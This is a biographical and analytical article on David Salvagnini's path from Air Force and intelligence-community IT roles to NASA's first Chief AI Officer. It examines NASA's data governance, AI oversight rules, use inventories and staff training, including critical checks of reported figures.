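# David Salvagnini: his career from the Air Force and US intelligence to NASA's first Chief AI Officer

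## Air Force service and work in US intelligence, to 2023

David Salvagnini is a retired US Air Force officer and former intelligence official who became NASA's first Chief AI Officer in May 2024. He had been the agency's Chief Data Officer since June 2023 and kept that post. Before joining NASA, he spent 21 years in the military and then 18 as a civilian, designing and running computer systems for US intelligence agencies.

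Federal agencies have three technology posts with similar names. A Chief Information Officer (CIO) is responsible for an agency's computers, networks, software and their security. Dooren (2026), in *NASA Names Sean Gallagher as Chief Information Officer*, describes the NASA job as covering the agency's entire portfolio. A Chief Data Officer (CDO) is responsible for how the agency organises, describes, shares and protects its data. FedScoop's *NASA appoints David Salvagnini as chief data officer* adds that the CDO is responsible for meeting the requirements of the Open Government Data Act. A Chief AI Officer (CAIO) coordinates and promotes the agency's use of AI and manages its risks. Govind (2024), in *NASA Names David Salvagnini as First Chief AI Officer*, summarised the NASA role as aligning AI strategy and planning across the agency.

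If engineers want a chatbot to summarise thirty years of test reports, the CIO's staff buy the software, connect it to the network and keep intruders out. The CDO's staff know where the reports are, which of them contain a contractor's trade secrets and who may read them. The CAIO decides whether the chatbot may work on those reports and how its answers must be checked. Salvagnini made much the same distinction when he spoke to Bordoloi (2025), in *Inside NASA's Data Command Center*. He said that data governance covers managing data and bringing it in, while AI governance covers judging projects, their risks and their responsible use.

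### The Air Force years

Salvagnini retired from the Air Force in May 2005 as a communications and computer systems officer after 21 years of service, which puts his start at about 1984. The public record contains little else about this period. His official NASA biography, *David Salvagnini*, mentions "a variety of leadership assignments" but gives no unit, posting or rank. The Org's *David Salvagnini*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists a bachelor's degree in communications and computer systems from Southern Illinois University, Carbondale, and later executive courses at Northwestern University's business school, including one in AI.

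Salvagnini may already have been working in the intelligence community, the group of US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, towards the end of his Air Force service. His civilian service in the community lasted 18 years, from May 2005 to June 2023. But OrangeSlices AI's *NASA adds Chief Data Officer* reproduces a LinkedIn post in which he wrote, on moving to NASA, of "22 years as an IT professional in the Intelligence Community". NASA's announcement of May 2024, carried in Space Coast Daily's *NASA Names David Salvagnini as the Agency's First Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, also credits him with more than 20 years of technology leadership there.

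The larger figures make sense if he began intelligence work around 2001, while still an Air Force officer. That is plausible, since the Air Force has its own intelligence organisation within the US intelligence community. But it is an inference, and no published source places him in an intelligence job before 2005. If he did start around 2001, about four years count towards both his 21 years in the Air Force and his 22 in intelligence. Adding the two would give 43 years of government work before NASA, when the true total is about 39.

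### The shared desktop

In the same month he left the Air Force, Salvagnini joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Defense Department's agency for military intelligence, as a civil servant. His early posts there, which NASA lists without dates, were deputy chief for infrastructure integration, deputy chief for applications operations, and acting chief of the infrastructure innovation division. These jobs involved building and running systems. He later became chief architect of a common desktop for the intelligence agencies, the first part of his work there on which there is much public detail.

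The agencies wanted a common desktop environment because each had its own network, desktop software and e-mail. Grant Schneider, then DIA's CIO, told Rosenberg (2012), in *DIA takes the lead on developing a common desktop environment*, that access depended largely on where a person sat, because you had to be on DIA's network to reach its data. Even a shared connection would not have solved everything. Pellerin (2013), in *Intel Officials Announce Community IT Enterprise Milestone*, reported that Al Tarasiuk, CIO for the whole community, told reporters that an analyst in one agency might be unable to reach certain data sets in another because of how their owners had originally set them up. The agencies all complied with the same security standards but implemented them differently.

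Schneider wanted DIA employees to be able to visit the National Security Agency, log in at any top-secret workstation and find their own e-mail and files. The bigger change would be in how the systems controlled access. Each piece of data would carry a security label, which the system would check against the requester's identity, role and clearances. The network the request came from would matter much less. Schneider expected this change to take a long time, with firewalls staying in place around the data centres in the meantime.

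The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence community, approved a plan in December 2011 and divided the work among agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency took on cloud computing. DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyses imagery, won the desktop work with a joint proposal. The whole programme was called the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise, and a web page by the director's office (ODNI) still describes it as the largest IT transformation in the community's history.

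Salvagnini did this work on a "joint duty" assignment, a posting that serves the intelligence community beyond the official's home agency. NASA says he was responsible for getting DIA and NGA to adopt the desktop and for moving over 57,000 people onto the common systems. It says only that he did this before June 2016.

The rollout began in August 2013 with a few thousand users at the two agencies. They got Windows 7 with ordinary office and collaboration tools, which the developers had modified for security, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *ICITE Builds From the Desktop Up*. The planners then paused for 60 days because Tarasiuk did not want to change course later and have to move the same users twice. By around the beginning of 2016, DIA and NGA had delivered more than 56,000 of the new desktops, according to Trajectory Magazine's *A Global Intelligence Enterprise*. The magazine counted desktops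 and NASA counts people, but the numbers are close enough to make NASA's believable. The desktop replacement that DIA had under way in early 2012 was much smaller, at about 12,000 machines.

The original plan was to give every agency the same software, with most users on the new infrastructure by fiscal year 2018. But in August 2018 John Sherman, by then the community's CIO, told a DIA conference that a single solution would not suit agencies with such different systems, security requirements and missions. Thoennes (2018), in *Striking a balance between compatibility and flexibility in the intelligence community*, reported that agencies could instead build what they needed, provided it met common standards for e-mail, chat and similar tools.

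This reflects less on Salvagnini's part of the project than it might seem to, because he moved the two agencies the desktop already suited, DIA and NGA. SIGNAL Magazine had reported at the start that they modelled it on their own internal work. Extending it to the other agencies was a later phase, and nothing in the public record shows that he led it.

### Senior posts at DIA

In June 2016 DIA appointed Salvagnini to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career federal managers, as senior technical officer for enterprise IT and cyber operations. He then held three other posts at the agency, probably in this order: deputy chief of the Enterprise Cyber and Infrastructure Services Division, CDO, and technical director in the office of the CIO. NASA's biography gives no dates for these posts but appears to list them from latest to earliest.

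The Org's summary of Salvagnini's career lists "Technical Director" and "Chief Information Officer" side by side, as if he had held both jobs. NASA gives the title as "Chief Information Office (CIO) Technical Director", which is a single job below the CIO. According to ODNI's *Chief Information Officer*, the office had more than 4,000 staff and $1 billion in resources under Douglas Cossa, DIA's CIO from July 2021, and ran services including the Defense Department's top-secret communications network.

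He also worked on AI at DIA. NASA credits him with supporting the deployment of AI capabilities there and the development of "analytic tradecraft related to AI use". Tradecraft here means analysts' methods for weighing sources, testing an explanation against alternatives and stating how confident they are. An analyst who uses a program to sort thousands of images or documents needs a method for deciding how far to trust the result.

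Nothing more is publicly known about this work. No published account names a system he helped to introduce, a method his staff wrote or a date when either came into use. Secrecy could easily explain the gap. In an official biography, "supported" could also mean anything from running a programme to providing its servers. It is hard to conclude more than that he had dealt with AI in an operational agency before NASA gave him responsibility for it.

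### Chief architect for the intelligence community

Salvagnini's last intelligence post was at ODNI, where he worked under the intelligence community's CIO as both chief architect and director of the Architecture and Integration Group. The Org lists his start date as March 2021. No first-hand source for that month has turned up, but it fits what is known of his predecessor, Cynthia Mendoza. She held both jobs before him, according to her AFCEA NOVA speaker profile, *Cynthia Mendoza* (the group was then a "division"), and she was chief architect in October 2020, when she gave an interview covered by ExecutiveGov (2020). He therefore probably started between autumn 2020 and spring 2021, and he stayed until he left for NASA in June 2023.

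The office's main product was the reference architecture, a shared technical design that separate organisations follow so that their systems can work together. Suppose one agency files a report on a foreign port under "location" and uses letters to mark who may read it, while a second agency's software searches under "place" and recognises only numbers. An analyst at the second agency who is entitled to read the report may not find it, or may find it but be unable to open it. The agencies could fix this by buying identical software, which is roughly what the shared desktop had tried to achieve, or they could agree on field names, markings and the format of requests, and each use any software that followed the agreement.

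ODNI's *CDR* is an example of the second approach. It is a reference architecture for finding and retrieving content across the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Its six components include search, description, delivery and query management.

Mendoza gave a more everyday example in the October 2020 interview, reported in Federal News Network's *ODNI's secret sauce to make sure they are all on the same IT standards page*. When the pandemic came, some agencies used Jabber for chat, others used Skype, and some had nothing. Her office offered the last group a third tool in a shared space and linked all three, so that staff could reach one another without switching tools. Agencies that didn't need chat could opt out. She called the work "primarily a people process", and she and her colleagues had spoken with as many of the 17 agencies as they could about their problems before writing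 any standards.

On paper, the office had the power to be much more forceful. Congress created the post of CIO for the intelligence community in December 2004. *Chief Information Officer*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets out the holder's powers, which centre on "enterprise architecture", the overall plan of an organisation's systems and how they connect. The CIO manages the community's requirements for this plan, has authority to approve every agency's purchases of related technology, directs the community's technology procurement, and must ensure that spending on IT and on research and development fits the plan. ODNI notes that these powers go beyond those Congress gave other federal CIOs. According to the text on govinfo, the general rules on agency CIOs' approval of technology contracts do not apply where the National Intelligence Program pays the full cost.

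All of these powers belong to the CIO, who exercises them under the Director of National Intelligence, and not to the chief architect. According to Mendoza's profile at AFCEA NOVA, the chief architect develops, coordinates and publishes the architecture. Salvagnini thus wrote the plan that someone else could use to approve or refuse a purchase. If he worked as Mendoza had, he would have relied mostly on getting the agencies to agree to the plan first.

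His share of the result is hard to determine. NASA credits him with working with US agencies and their partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to develop and implement reference architectures for data sharing, IT infrastructure and "foundational AI services". But the framework predated his tenure. FedTech's *Intelligence Community Takes a New Approach to Interoperability* (2021) describes a revised strategy that each agency could carry out in its own way. The strategy appeared while he was probably in the post, though no source connects him with it by name.

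The work on data continued after Salvagnini left. Mendoza had already counted a data reference architecture among the foundations of the framework in 2020, and ODNI finalised a new one in November 2024, about seventeen months after Salvagnini's departure. Federal News Network's *Eyeing 'AI at scale,' intel community aims to get data house in order* described the data of the agencies, by then 18, as still a scattered and often disorganised patchwork.

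In his LinkedIn post, Salvagnini said he was leaving because it was time to broaden his experience and join "an entirely different mission". He later told Bordoloi that the intelligence agencies' default was to protect data and release it only to people who needed to know. At NASA, he found that much of the mission data and research was open to the public, with restrictions only on what was sensitive or proprietary. He said he had really enjoyed the change.

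## Chief Data Officer at NASA and the creation of the Chief AI Officer post, 2023 to 2024

Salvagnini moved directly from ODNI to NASA, where he started as CDO on 4 June 2023, according to FedScoop. The job had been open for eight months. His predecessor, Ron Thompson, retired on 30 September 2022 after more than three years at NASA, according to MeriTalk. Thompson was the agency's first CDO and left behind the Enterprise Data Platform, a shared set of tools for labelling, securing, analysing and displaying data. One of his last tasks, according to FedScoop's *NASA data platform receives key authorization as CDO prepares to depart*, was to obtain the security approval that would let NASA connect its most sensitive data to the platform.

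Besides wanting a different mission, Salvagnini expected NASA to stretch him "personally and professionally", he wrote in the LinkedIn post reproduced by OrangeSlices AI. He also looked forward to working with data specialists in government, companies and universities. These are common reasons for changing jobs, and he does not seem to have explained the move more fully since.

### Federated governance

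The data Salvagnini took charge of at NASA varied widely. The agency concentrates specialisms such as aeronautics and earth science at particular sites, as Computing's *It's all about the mission* explained in an interview with Thompson, and those sites are largely autonomous. In Federal News Network's *Meet something new for NASA*, an interview from mid-2024, Salvagnini said staff have to manage science, wind tunnel, personnel, contract, cybersecurity and financial data differently. Outside researchers should be able to download most of the science data, but not personnel files or a contractor's prices. Wind tunnel readings are hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and how the engineers had set the instruments.

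His early priority was to get NASA's staff to share more data. In 2023 he said in Federal News Network's *At NASA, ‘data fuels everything we do’* that sharing starts with discovery, because people have to find data before they can expect anyone to share it. He wanted a single search page covering every index at the agency. But it would not help where owners withheld data because they knew its value or feared that outsiders would misread it. Salvagnini thought the fear had some basis, since a non-specialist could easily draw a wrong conclusion from some of NASA's more sophisticated data sets.

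Data is easiest to find when everyone describes it in the same way, but decisions about its use need someone who understands it. Salvagnini addressed both needs with federated governance, in which headquarters sets common rules and each centre or mission organisation adds rules suited to its own work. He said in mid-2024 that he had spent his first year building this arrangement, and NASA (2024) wrote it into a directive that took effect on 3 December.

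Every centre, mission directorate and headquarters staff office must now appoint a Senior Data Official, who is accountable for its data. That official appoints data stewards, who manage the data day to day, and data custodians, who run the systems that hold it. If an engineer in Ohio needs wind tunnel results from a NASA centre in California, a steward in California drafts an agreement on how the engineer may use them, the Senior Data Official approves it, and a custodian grants access. If the two centres cannot agree, the dispute can go to the agency's Data Governance Board, where the CDO makes the final decision.

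NASA was stricter about how its organisations describe data than about how they make decisions. Senior Data Officials must list their data sets and catalogue them as the CDO directs, and stewards must follow a NASA standard when describing them. But each organisation can choose whether to set up its own data board. The intelligence agencies' reference architectures had worked in much the same way.

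Salvagnini gave two reasons for rejecting a uniform rule. In Aerospace America's *David Salvagnini, NASA's chief AI officer*, he said he could not possibly know the peculiarities of every type of data, so people closer to the work had to speak for it. He also thought staff would resist, telling Federal News Network that a take-it-or-leave-it system from headquarters would not win friends in any organisation, particularly NASA.

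Salvagnini may have chosen a federated approach as much because a single system was likely to meet resistance as because of the limits of his own knowledge. He had noted in 2023 that some NASA organisations were already setting up data governance without instruction from him, and the science directorate had had its own chief data officer, Kevin Murphy, since April 2021. A single system would have meant dismantling arrangements that people had built for themselves. The drawback of the federated approach is that the common catalogue depends on a large number of officials and stewards, many of whom may have other jobs.

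### From "responsible official" to Chief AI Officer

NASA had used AI for decades before it had a Chief AI Officer. *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2023) gives examples ranging from the Perseverance rover, which maps the Martian ground ahead and plans a safe path without waiting for controllers on Earth, to a program that counts free parking spaces at one of the centres. NASA (2022) explained in a plan for responsible AI that it had no single "AI office" because it used AI to build tools for its programmes and did not treat AI research as a separate field.

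Formal responsibility for AI across NASA began with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The order set nine principles for federal use of AI, including that it should be lawful, reliable, secure and open to monitoring. Section 8(c) gave each agency 30 days to name the "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate putting the principles into practice. NASA's 2022 plan named Bhavya Lal, who headed its technology policy office, and Kate Calvin, its Chief Scientist. Their duties were to compile a list of NASA's AI uses, develop policy, provide training and respond to auditors.

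The Inspector General published the audit on 3 May 2023, a month before Salvagnini arrived. The auditors found three different definitions of AI in use at NASA, and staff said they relied on their own understanding of the term when deciding what to report. The agency usually managed AI as part of larger projects and did not track it separately, so officials compiling an inventory had to ask individual users and then check their replies. The auditors addressed their recommendations jointly to the head of the technology policy office, the Chief Scientist, the CIO and the Chief Financial Officer, which suggests that responsibility for AI was widely spread.

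President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 called for a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to lead on AI at each agency. Section 10.1(b), as published on govinfo, gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential policy, 150 days to issue guidance. Agencies would then have 60 days to name a CAIO. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, is dated 28 March 2024, the 150th day, so agencies had until 27 May.

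NASA had started work well before then. When Biden issued the order, the agency asked Salvagnini to lead what he called a "tiger team", a temporary group set up to deal with a particular problem. He told Aerospace America that he had urged NASA's leaders to have the new officer do more than comply with White House instructions. He thought that few people rally behind compliance and that the officer would get further by helping NASA's organisations adopt AI responsibly. After its study, the team took its recommendations to the Deputy Administrator and the Administrator, Bill Nelson, who headed the agency. On 13 May 2024, two weeks before the deadline, NASA announced that Nelson had named Salvagnini CAIO, effective immediately.

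Salvagnini led the study that recommended putting the CDO in charge of AI, and as CDO he then received the post. He has said so openly. OMB had listed CDOs among the officials who could take the job, and Nelson made the choice, which makes the appointment less odd. However, NASA does not appear to have published the study, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously the team considered a separate officer, or whether Salvagnini stepped aside from any discussion of names.

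Nextgov's *NASA names first head of AI* called Salvagnini the agency's first "official" chief AI officer. He was the first person at NASA to hold the title, but Calvin had agency-wide responsibility for AI before him, serving as acting responsible AI official until his appointment. Biden's order included her section 8(c) duties among those of the new CAIOs, so Salvagnini took over her job as part of a broader one.

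### One officer or two

The team had considered appointing separate officers for data and AI before it recommended combining the posts. OMB allowed an existing official to become Chief AI Officer if that person had "significant expertise in AI". At large agencies such as NASA, AI specifically had to be a primary role of the officer, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general", but the wording "a primary role" allowed the officer to have another.

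Public accounts of Salvagnini's AI work at DIA are so vague that it is hard to judge whether he met the condition on expertise. If his experience was mostly in data and IT, that would not have been unusual among federal CAIOs. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford University white paper, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) examined the backgrounds of 80 CAIOs whose names agencies had made public by October 2024, and few appeared to have worked in jobs focused on AI. One CAIO who spoke to the researchers anonymously thought the members of the government's council of CAIOs knew too little about AI.

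Salvagnini told Federal News Network that the data and AI roles should be under one leader "for the time being". He argued that an organisation cannot have AI without data, and that staff have to manage data in particular ways throughout its life before an AI system can use it well. If one laboratory records speed in knots and another in metres per second, and neither labels the unit, a model trained on both sets of records will learn false patterns. He also argued that data governance and AI governance are connected and might one day merge. Before NASA could use a program to help sort job applications, for instance, it would have to settle who may see the applicants' records and whether the program treats applicants fairly.

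His premises about data have good support. In a September 2024 plan for OMB, NASA (2024) named the need to prepare data for AI as one of its main barriers to adoption, along with access to tools and the quality of generative AI's output. Salvagnini later told Bordoloi that the data problems in a project were often harder than the AI ones.

But the premises show only that the two officers would have to work closely together. AI also depends on networks, computing power and security, so the same reasoning would support giving the job to the CIO. Of the CAIOs whom Wang and colleagues identified, 29% were also CIOs and 15% were also CDOs. The possible merger of governance would be a stronger reason for having one officer, but it had not happened when Salvagnini spoke to Bordoloi in 2025. He said that NASA kept the two functions distinct, and that having one executive over both helped to integrate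 them.

The main argument against combining the posts is that a second job divides the holder's attention. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 CAIOs, or 89%, held another post. Some agencies defended this as practical, saying they had little time or money and an insider already knew the systems and the people. Money seems to have been short. About two-thirds of agencies asked Congress for no AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. Leaving aside the Defense Department's far larger request, the others sought an average of $270,000 for the CAIO's office, enough to pay for a senior official and perhaps an assistant.

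CAIOs at larger agencies, however, told the researchers that a full-time officer would have advantages, because the AI work was complex and they also had to answer questions from Congress, auditors and the press. Some thought small agencies might not have enough work to justify a separate post. The researchers did not state how many officials held these opinions, or test whether agencies with a full-time CAIO managed AI any better. But NASA, with about 18,000 employees and AI in use across its missions, looks much more like the agencies whose CAIOs saw advantages in a full-time post.

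Salvagnini responded by delegating. By mid-2024 he had a deputy chief AI officer, had just selected a deputy CDO to handle much of the data work, and was hiring more AI staff. He compared himself to a CIO, who oversees many kinds of work through a team. Delegating is a reasonable way to manage the workload. It helps less with decisions that only the person in charge can make, and he acknowledged in the same interview that after a year he still understood only a small part of so vast an organisation.

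The combination was also supposed to be provisional. Salvagnini said his team had recommended reviewing it after six months and then every year, and that NASA might change the arrangement as a result. The first review would have been due around November 2024. No result from that review or any later one has turned up in public, and it is unclear whether NASA carried them out.

NASA still kept the chief data officer and chief AI officer posts together. In his slides *Project Management and AI*, dated 18 September 2025, Salvagnini presented the data and AI staff as "One Integrated Team". After he left, NASA gave both jobs to Kevin Murphy on an acting basis. According to NASA's *Kevin Murphy*, he also remained the science directorate's chief data officer and led the agency's high-end computing work.

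## What the combined post covered and where its authority ended

Salvagnini did both jobs from within the CIO's organisation. He told Federal News Network that, unlike many of his colleagues there, he did not deliver IT services. He called himself the "functional advocate" for giving NASA's staff AI tools.

Salvagnini worked with the CIO, Jeff Seaton, to make the tools available sooner, mainly for security reasons. He argued that people were used to having chatbots at home and would find ways to use outside ones for work if NASA offered nothing similar. A contractor's prices or an unpublished design could then end up on a system whose operator had no duty to protect them, so he preferred to give people tools inside NASA's protected network. In his September 2025 slides, he referred staff to a list of approved generative AI tools, which produce text, images or code on request, and told them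 to expect the full version of Microsoft's Copilot in October.

By then his deputies were Krista Kinnard for AI and Sara Cermenaro for data. Anna Steers-Smith advised on AI strategy and planned which technology to introduce, and Martin Garcia Jr. led efforts to get staff to adopt it. The slides describe Salvagnini's job as setting the direction for data and AI and advocating for resources, which suggests that other people decided his budget.

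The CIO's organisation also had limited reach. NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2026) reported that the organisation was responsible for about 51% of the agency's desktops, laptops and servers. The rest were managed by the mission directorates and centres, which have their own budgets and lines of authority.

The auditors had seen the effect of this on "zero trust", a security method in which systems keep checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. In March 2025 they found that the CIO's office had made progress on the equipment it ran itself, but that work on the missions' equipment had not started. They blamed this largely on the two sides not consistently working together. Salvagnini faced the same divide in his work on AI, though that may have gone better than cybersecurity.

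### The AI Strategy Board

NASA tried to bridge the divide with a board of senior officials, the AI Strategy Board, which it had set up by September 2024. The board's formal charter took effect on 28 January 2025. Under the charter (NASA, 2025), the board was to approve an AI strategy and the annual report on NASA's AI uses, review AI policies and monitor how the agency handled the risks. Its members were the heads of the mission directorates, or their deputies, and representatives of offices such as finance, law, procurement, safety and engineering. They were to meet every three months or as needed.

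The Deputy Administrator, NASA's second most senior official, chaired the board and alone made its decisions, without a vote. Everyone else, including Salvagnini, gave advice. As alternate chair, Salvagnini could decide only in the Deputy Administrator's absence. The charter does not define "absence", so the term could perhaps cover a vacant post as well as a missed meeting.

The chair's decisions were not always final. The board answered to the Mission Support Council, and on matters with a significant effect across NASA it could only recommend a decision to the council's chair. Officials could also appeal the board's decisions to the council, though NASA expected appeals to be rare.

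Salvagnini's influence would therefore have come mostly from preparing what the board discussed, and it could have been substantial even though he did not make the final decision. Much of this work fell to the AI Strategic Working Group, made up of NASA staff chosen for their knowledge of AI and its governance. The group drafted policies, developed the inventory of AI uses, designed the procedure for checking risky ones and made recommendations to him. The charter requires the board to keep records, but NASA does not appear to have published its minutes, so it is hard to tell how often the deputy took his advice.

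### Safety, rights and waivers

Under NASA's September 2024 compliance plan for OMB, Salvagnini had more direct duties. He was overseeing an update of the CIO's May 2023 guidance on generative AI, and he could issue temporary policy memoranda when a new problem came up. His team had to track the riskier uses of AI, and he had to review any request to exempt one from federal safeguards.

M-24-10, the OMB memorandum then in force, applied these safeguards to safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. AI was safety-impacting if its output led to actions or decisions that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was rights-impacting if its output was a main basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

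Salvagnini's examples of safety-impacting AI were programs that help move vehicles on land, at sea, in the air or in space, and experiments with AI in air traffic control. His main example of rights-impacting AI was a program that sorts job applicants, which NASA was considering in mid-2024 but not using. He expected NASA to have far fewer rights-impacting uses than many other agencies because it does not decide claims for health care, education benefits or housing, and it holds little personal data about the public. That seems right, although a single hiring program at an agency of NASA's size could affect many applicants.

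Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum safeguards to both classes, obtain a waiver or an extension, or stop using the AI. The safeguards included assessing the AI's likely effects, testing it in realistic conditions, having it independently evaluated and monitoring it during use.

Suppose engineers at a NASA centre build a program that suggests the order in which aircraft should land, and want controllers to try it with real flights. The program is invented, but the tools NASA listed for 2024 do include some for air traffic control. The engineers and their managers first assess whether the program counts as AI and whether it could affect safety. A bad suggestion could do no harm while they were testing the program on recordings of last year's traffic. With real flights, it might lead a controller to bring two aircraft too close together, so they should class the program as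 safety-impacting. Salvagnini's team then checks their assessment and helps settle unclear cases.

If the program meets every requirement except the independent evaluation, NASA would prefer to help the engineers comply, using a plan with dates for each step. It could also look at what the mission would lose by retiring the program, or consider a waiver.

According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), M-24-10 let a CAIO waive a safeguard only if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The landing program would probably not qualify, since an evaluation would delay the trial without putting anyone in danger.

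If the engineers applied anyway, they would write the request with AI leaders from their organisation, members of Salvagnini's team and safety officials. A separate sub-team would review it independently. Salvagnini would then review it himself and decide jointly with other officials who had approval authority, such as the Chief Engineer. If they granted the waiver, he would have to report it to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year.

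Under NASA's plan, Salvagnini therefore had to share a power that OMB had given to CAIOs. This makes sense for a program that affects aircraft, because the Chief Engineer's staff are likely to understand the danger better than a data official. But the plan does not make clear what would happen if the approving officials disagreed.

The procedure also relies heavily on the people who want to use the AI. If the engineers wrongly class their program as harmless, Salvagnini's team has to spot the mistake using information the engineers supplied. The independent review may not be fully independent either, since members of his team could help write a request that he later reviews. But the engineers know the program best, and a headquarters team could hardly examine every AI tool at NASA from scratch.

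NASA regarded an order to stop using non-compliant AI as a last resort. The question could go up through the governance bodies to the Deputy Administrator, and the plan does not clearly give Salvagnini the power to issue such an order himself. It is not publicly known whether NASA ever issued such an order or granted a waiver. FedScoop found roughly 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025, not including NASA's, and none disclosed an approved waiver.

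### Counting NASA's uses of AI

NASA must report an inventory of its AI uses every year. Salvagnini said in mid-2024 that it had reported more than 400 in the past. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the number at 390 for fiscal year 2022, the most of any agency.

Most of the uses that agencies reported that year were only plans. NASA's list shrank by 84% when the agency removed planned projects in October 2022, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. If the list had started with about 390 entries, about 60 would have been left.

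Salvagnini expected the inventory to grow in some areas but thought rule changes might shrink it "a little bit" in others. GAO's count of NASA's uses fell from 33 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. Over that period, the number rose at eight of the 11 agencies in GAO's table, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, where it went from 40 to 229.

This probably reflects what NASA counted more than how much AI it used. NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2024 describes the list as covering AI tools the agency had developed itself and was already using, and adds that many of the projects staff submitted were still in development. A chatbot bought from a supplier would not fit that description, even if thousands of employees used it. This may be why GAO counted no generative AI uses at NASA in 2024, compared with 116 at the Department of Health and Human Services. The list did include the Perseverance rover's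 navigation software, a network for monitoring volcanoes and a system for managing staff purchase cards.

NASA also planned a more complete internal registry, which would include uses the agency did not have to report and would archive old entries instead of deleting them. An engineer who wanted to detect faults in a pump, for example, could look up colleagues who had already built something similar. In September 2025, releasing an updated registry was still one of Salvagnini's priorities.

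The rules changed again that year, when OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to certify common uses of commercial AI on a form instead of describing each one. The form was due on 22 December, about seven weeks after Salvagnini began leaving NASA. By 2026 NASA's *AI Inventory* page described the list as covering AI used for research and for creating tools and models for public benefit. Counts before and after these changes are not comparable, so a longer list would not in itself mean that NASA was using more AI.

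### The data strategy

Salvagnini's other job had its own strategy for fiscal years 2025 to 2027. His slides summarise it as three goals, each meant to address a weakness in how NASA handled its data.

| Goal | Weakness | Planned remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated data management | Inconsistent governance and a lack of effectively managed data | Common procedures, policies and standards |
| Data culture | No mature data culture across the agency | Better data skills, designated data roles and a revived community of data staff |
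| Data technology | No agency-wide view or central management of data | A "Data Management Hub" where staff can find data and trace its origin |

These are frank admissions for an official who had been CDO for more than two years. The hub is close to the single search page he had wanted in 2023, and the designated roles match the ones NASA made compulsory in December 2024. But in September 2025 he still listed establishing the federated data framework as a priority, so the rules seem to have existed for some time before NASA's organisations fully followed them.

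According to NASA OIG, the agency's workforce shrank by about 20% between 2023 and July 2025, to roughly 14,000, which left fewer people to take on the new data roles. The slides don't include measurements of how well NASA managed its data, so it is hard to judge how much had improved since Salvagnini arrived.

### New federal rules and a missing strategy

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had created the CAIO posts. The AI Strategy Board's charter took effect eight days later and still cited the order as part of its authority. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with another memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies kept their CAIOs, so Salvagnini's post remained.

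M-25-21 replaced the safety-impacting and rights-impacting classes with a single class, high-impact AI, which covers AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety, including through legally binding decisions. Agencies have to judge the AI by its output and potential risks, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The invented landing program would therefore count as high-impact even if a controller approved every suggestion. A program that sorted job applicants could also count.

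In the new memorandum, OMB still required agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they could not properly reduce its risk. They also had to have a plan for suspending any that was not performing well enough. NASA could try to fix a program first, but it could not keep using it indefinitely just to avoid the inconvenience of stopping.

Agencies also had to publish a new compliance plan and an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. NASA did not give FedScoop either document and mentioned the government shutdown in its reply. The shutdown began on 1 October, the day after the deadline, so it better explains NASA's delay in supplying the documents than its failure to publish them on time.

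NASA does not appear to have published either document since, or the agency-wide strategy it had promised for March 2025. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, has a list of agency plans and strategies with entries as late as March 2026 and none for NASA. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the General Services Administration, which did publish a compliance plan.

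NASA had an AI strategy in some form by 18 September 2025, when Salvagnini presented its goals. The goals were to make fuller use of AI across the workforce, expand its use in missions, and introduce AI tools into NASA's operations faster while keeping them secure. A change of rules may have caused part of the delay, because NASA had promised a strategy that met the requirements of M-24-10, and OMB replaced that memorandum within days of the March deadline.

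NASA's Earth science data programme has published its own strategy for using AI throughout the life of its data, from producing and curating records onwards, but the strategy applies only to that programme.

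## Staff training, public statements on AI risk and departure, 2024 to 2026

Salvagnini started training NASA's staff to use AI long before he had a strategy to present. Soon after he became Chief AI Officer in May 2024, he launched the "Summer of AI", three months of training and other events across the agency.

Salvagnini had to train staff with very different levels of knowledge about AI. He told Aerospace America that some had doctorates in the field and had built careers on one specialised use of AI, while others had first heard of it when ChatGPT was in the news. He wanted the specialists to take part too, because someone who has spent years on robot navigation may never have had to think about privacy or whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly.

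### How many people the campaign reached

A year later, at a conference on 10 July 2025, Salvagnini called the campaign "quite, quite successful". MeriTalk reported his figures of roughly 4,000 participants in 40 events over 90 days and a 300 percent increase in employees taking their first AI training. He also said the campaign had "directly touched about one-third of the entire NASA workforce".

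The last claim looks too high. NASA had about 18,000 employees in the summer of 2024, so 4,000 participants would be about 22% of them, and a third would be 6,000. Dividing by the roughly 14,000 employees of July 2025 gives about 29%, but the campaign took place the year before. Salvagnini may also have been counting people who took an online course but attended none of the events.

The true share could just as easily be below 22%. If the 4,000 is a count of attendances and people went to an average of two events each, only 2,000 people took part. Any contractors among them would lower the share of employees further.

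A 300 percent increase means four times as many people, but no published account gives the starting number, so the rise could have been from 50 to 200 or from 1,000 to 4,000.

These figures measure attendance, not whether anyone learned to write a better request, spot a wrong answer or keep a contractor's prices out of a public chatbot. NASA could have tested this fairly cheaply, for example by giving staff an AI summary that left out one failed test from a test report, and counting how many noticed before and after a course. No such evaluation has turned up.

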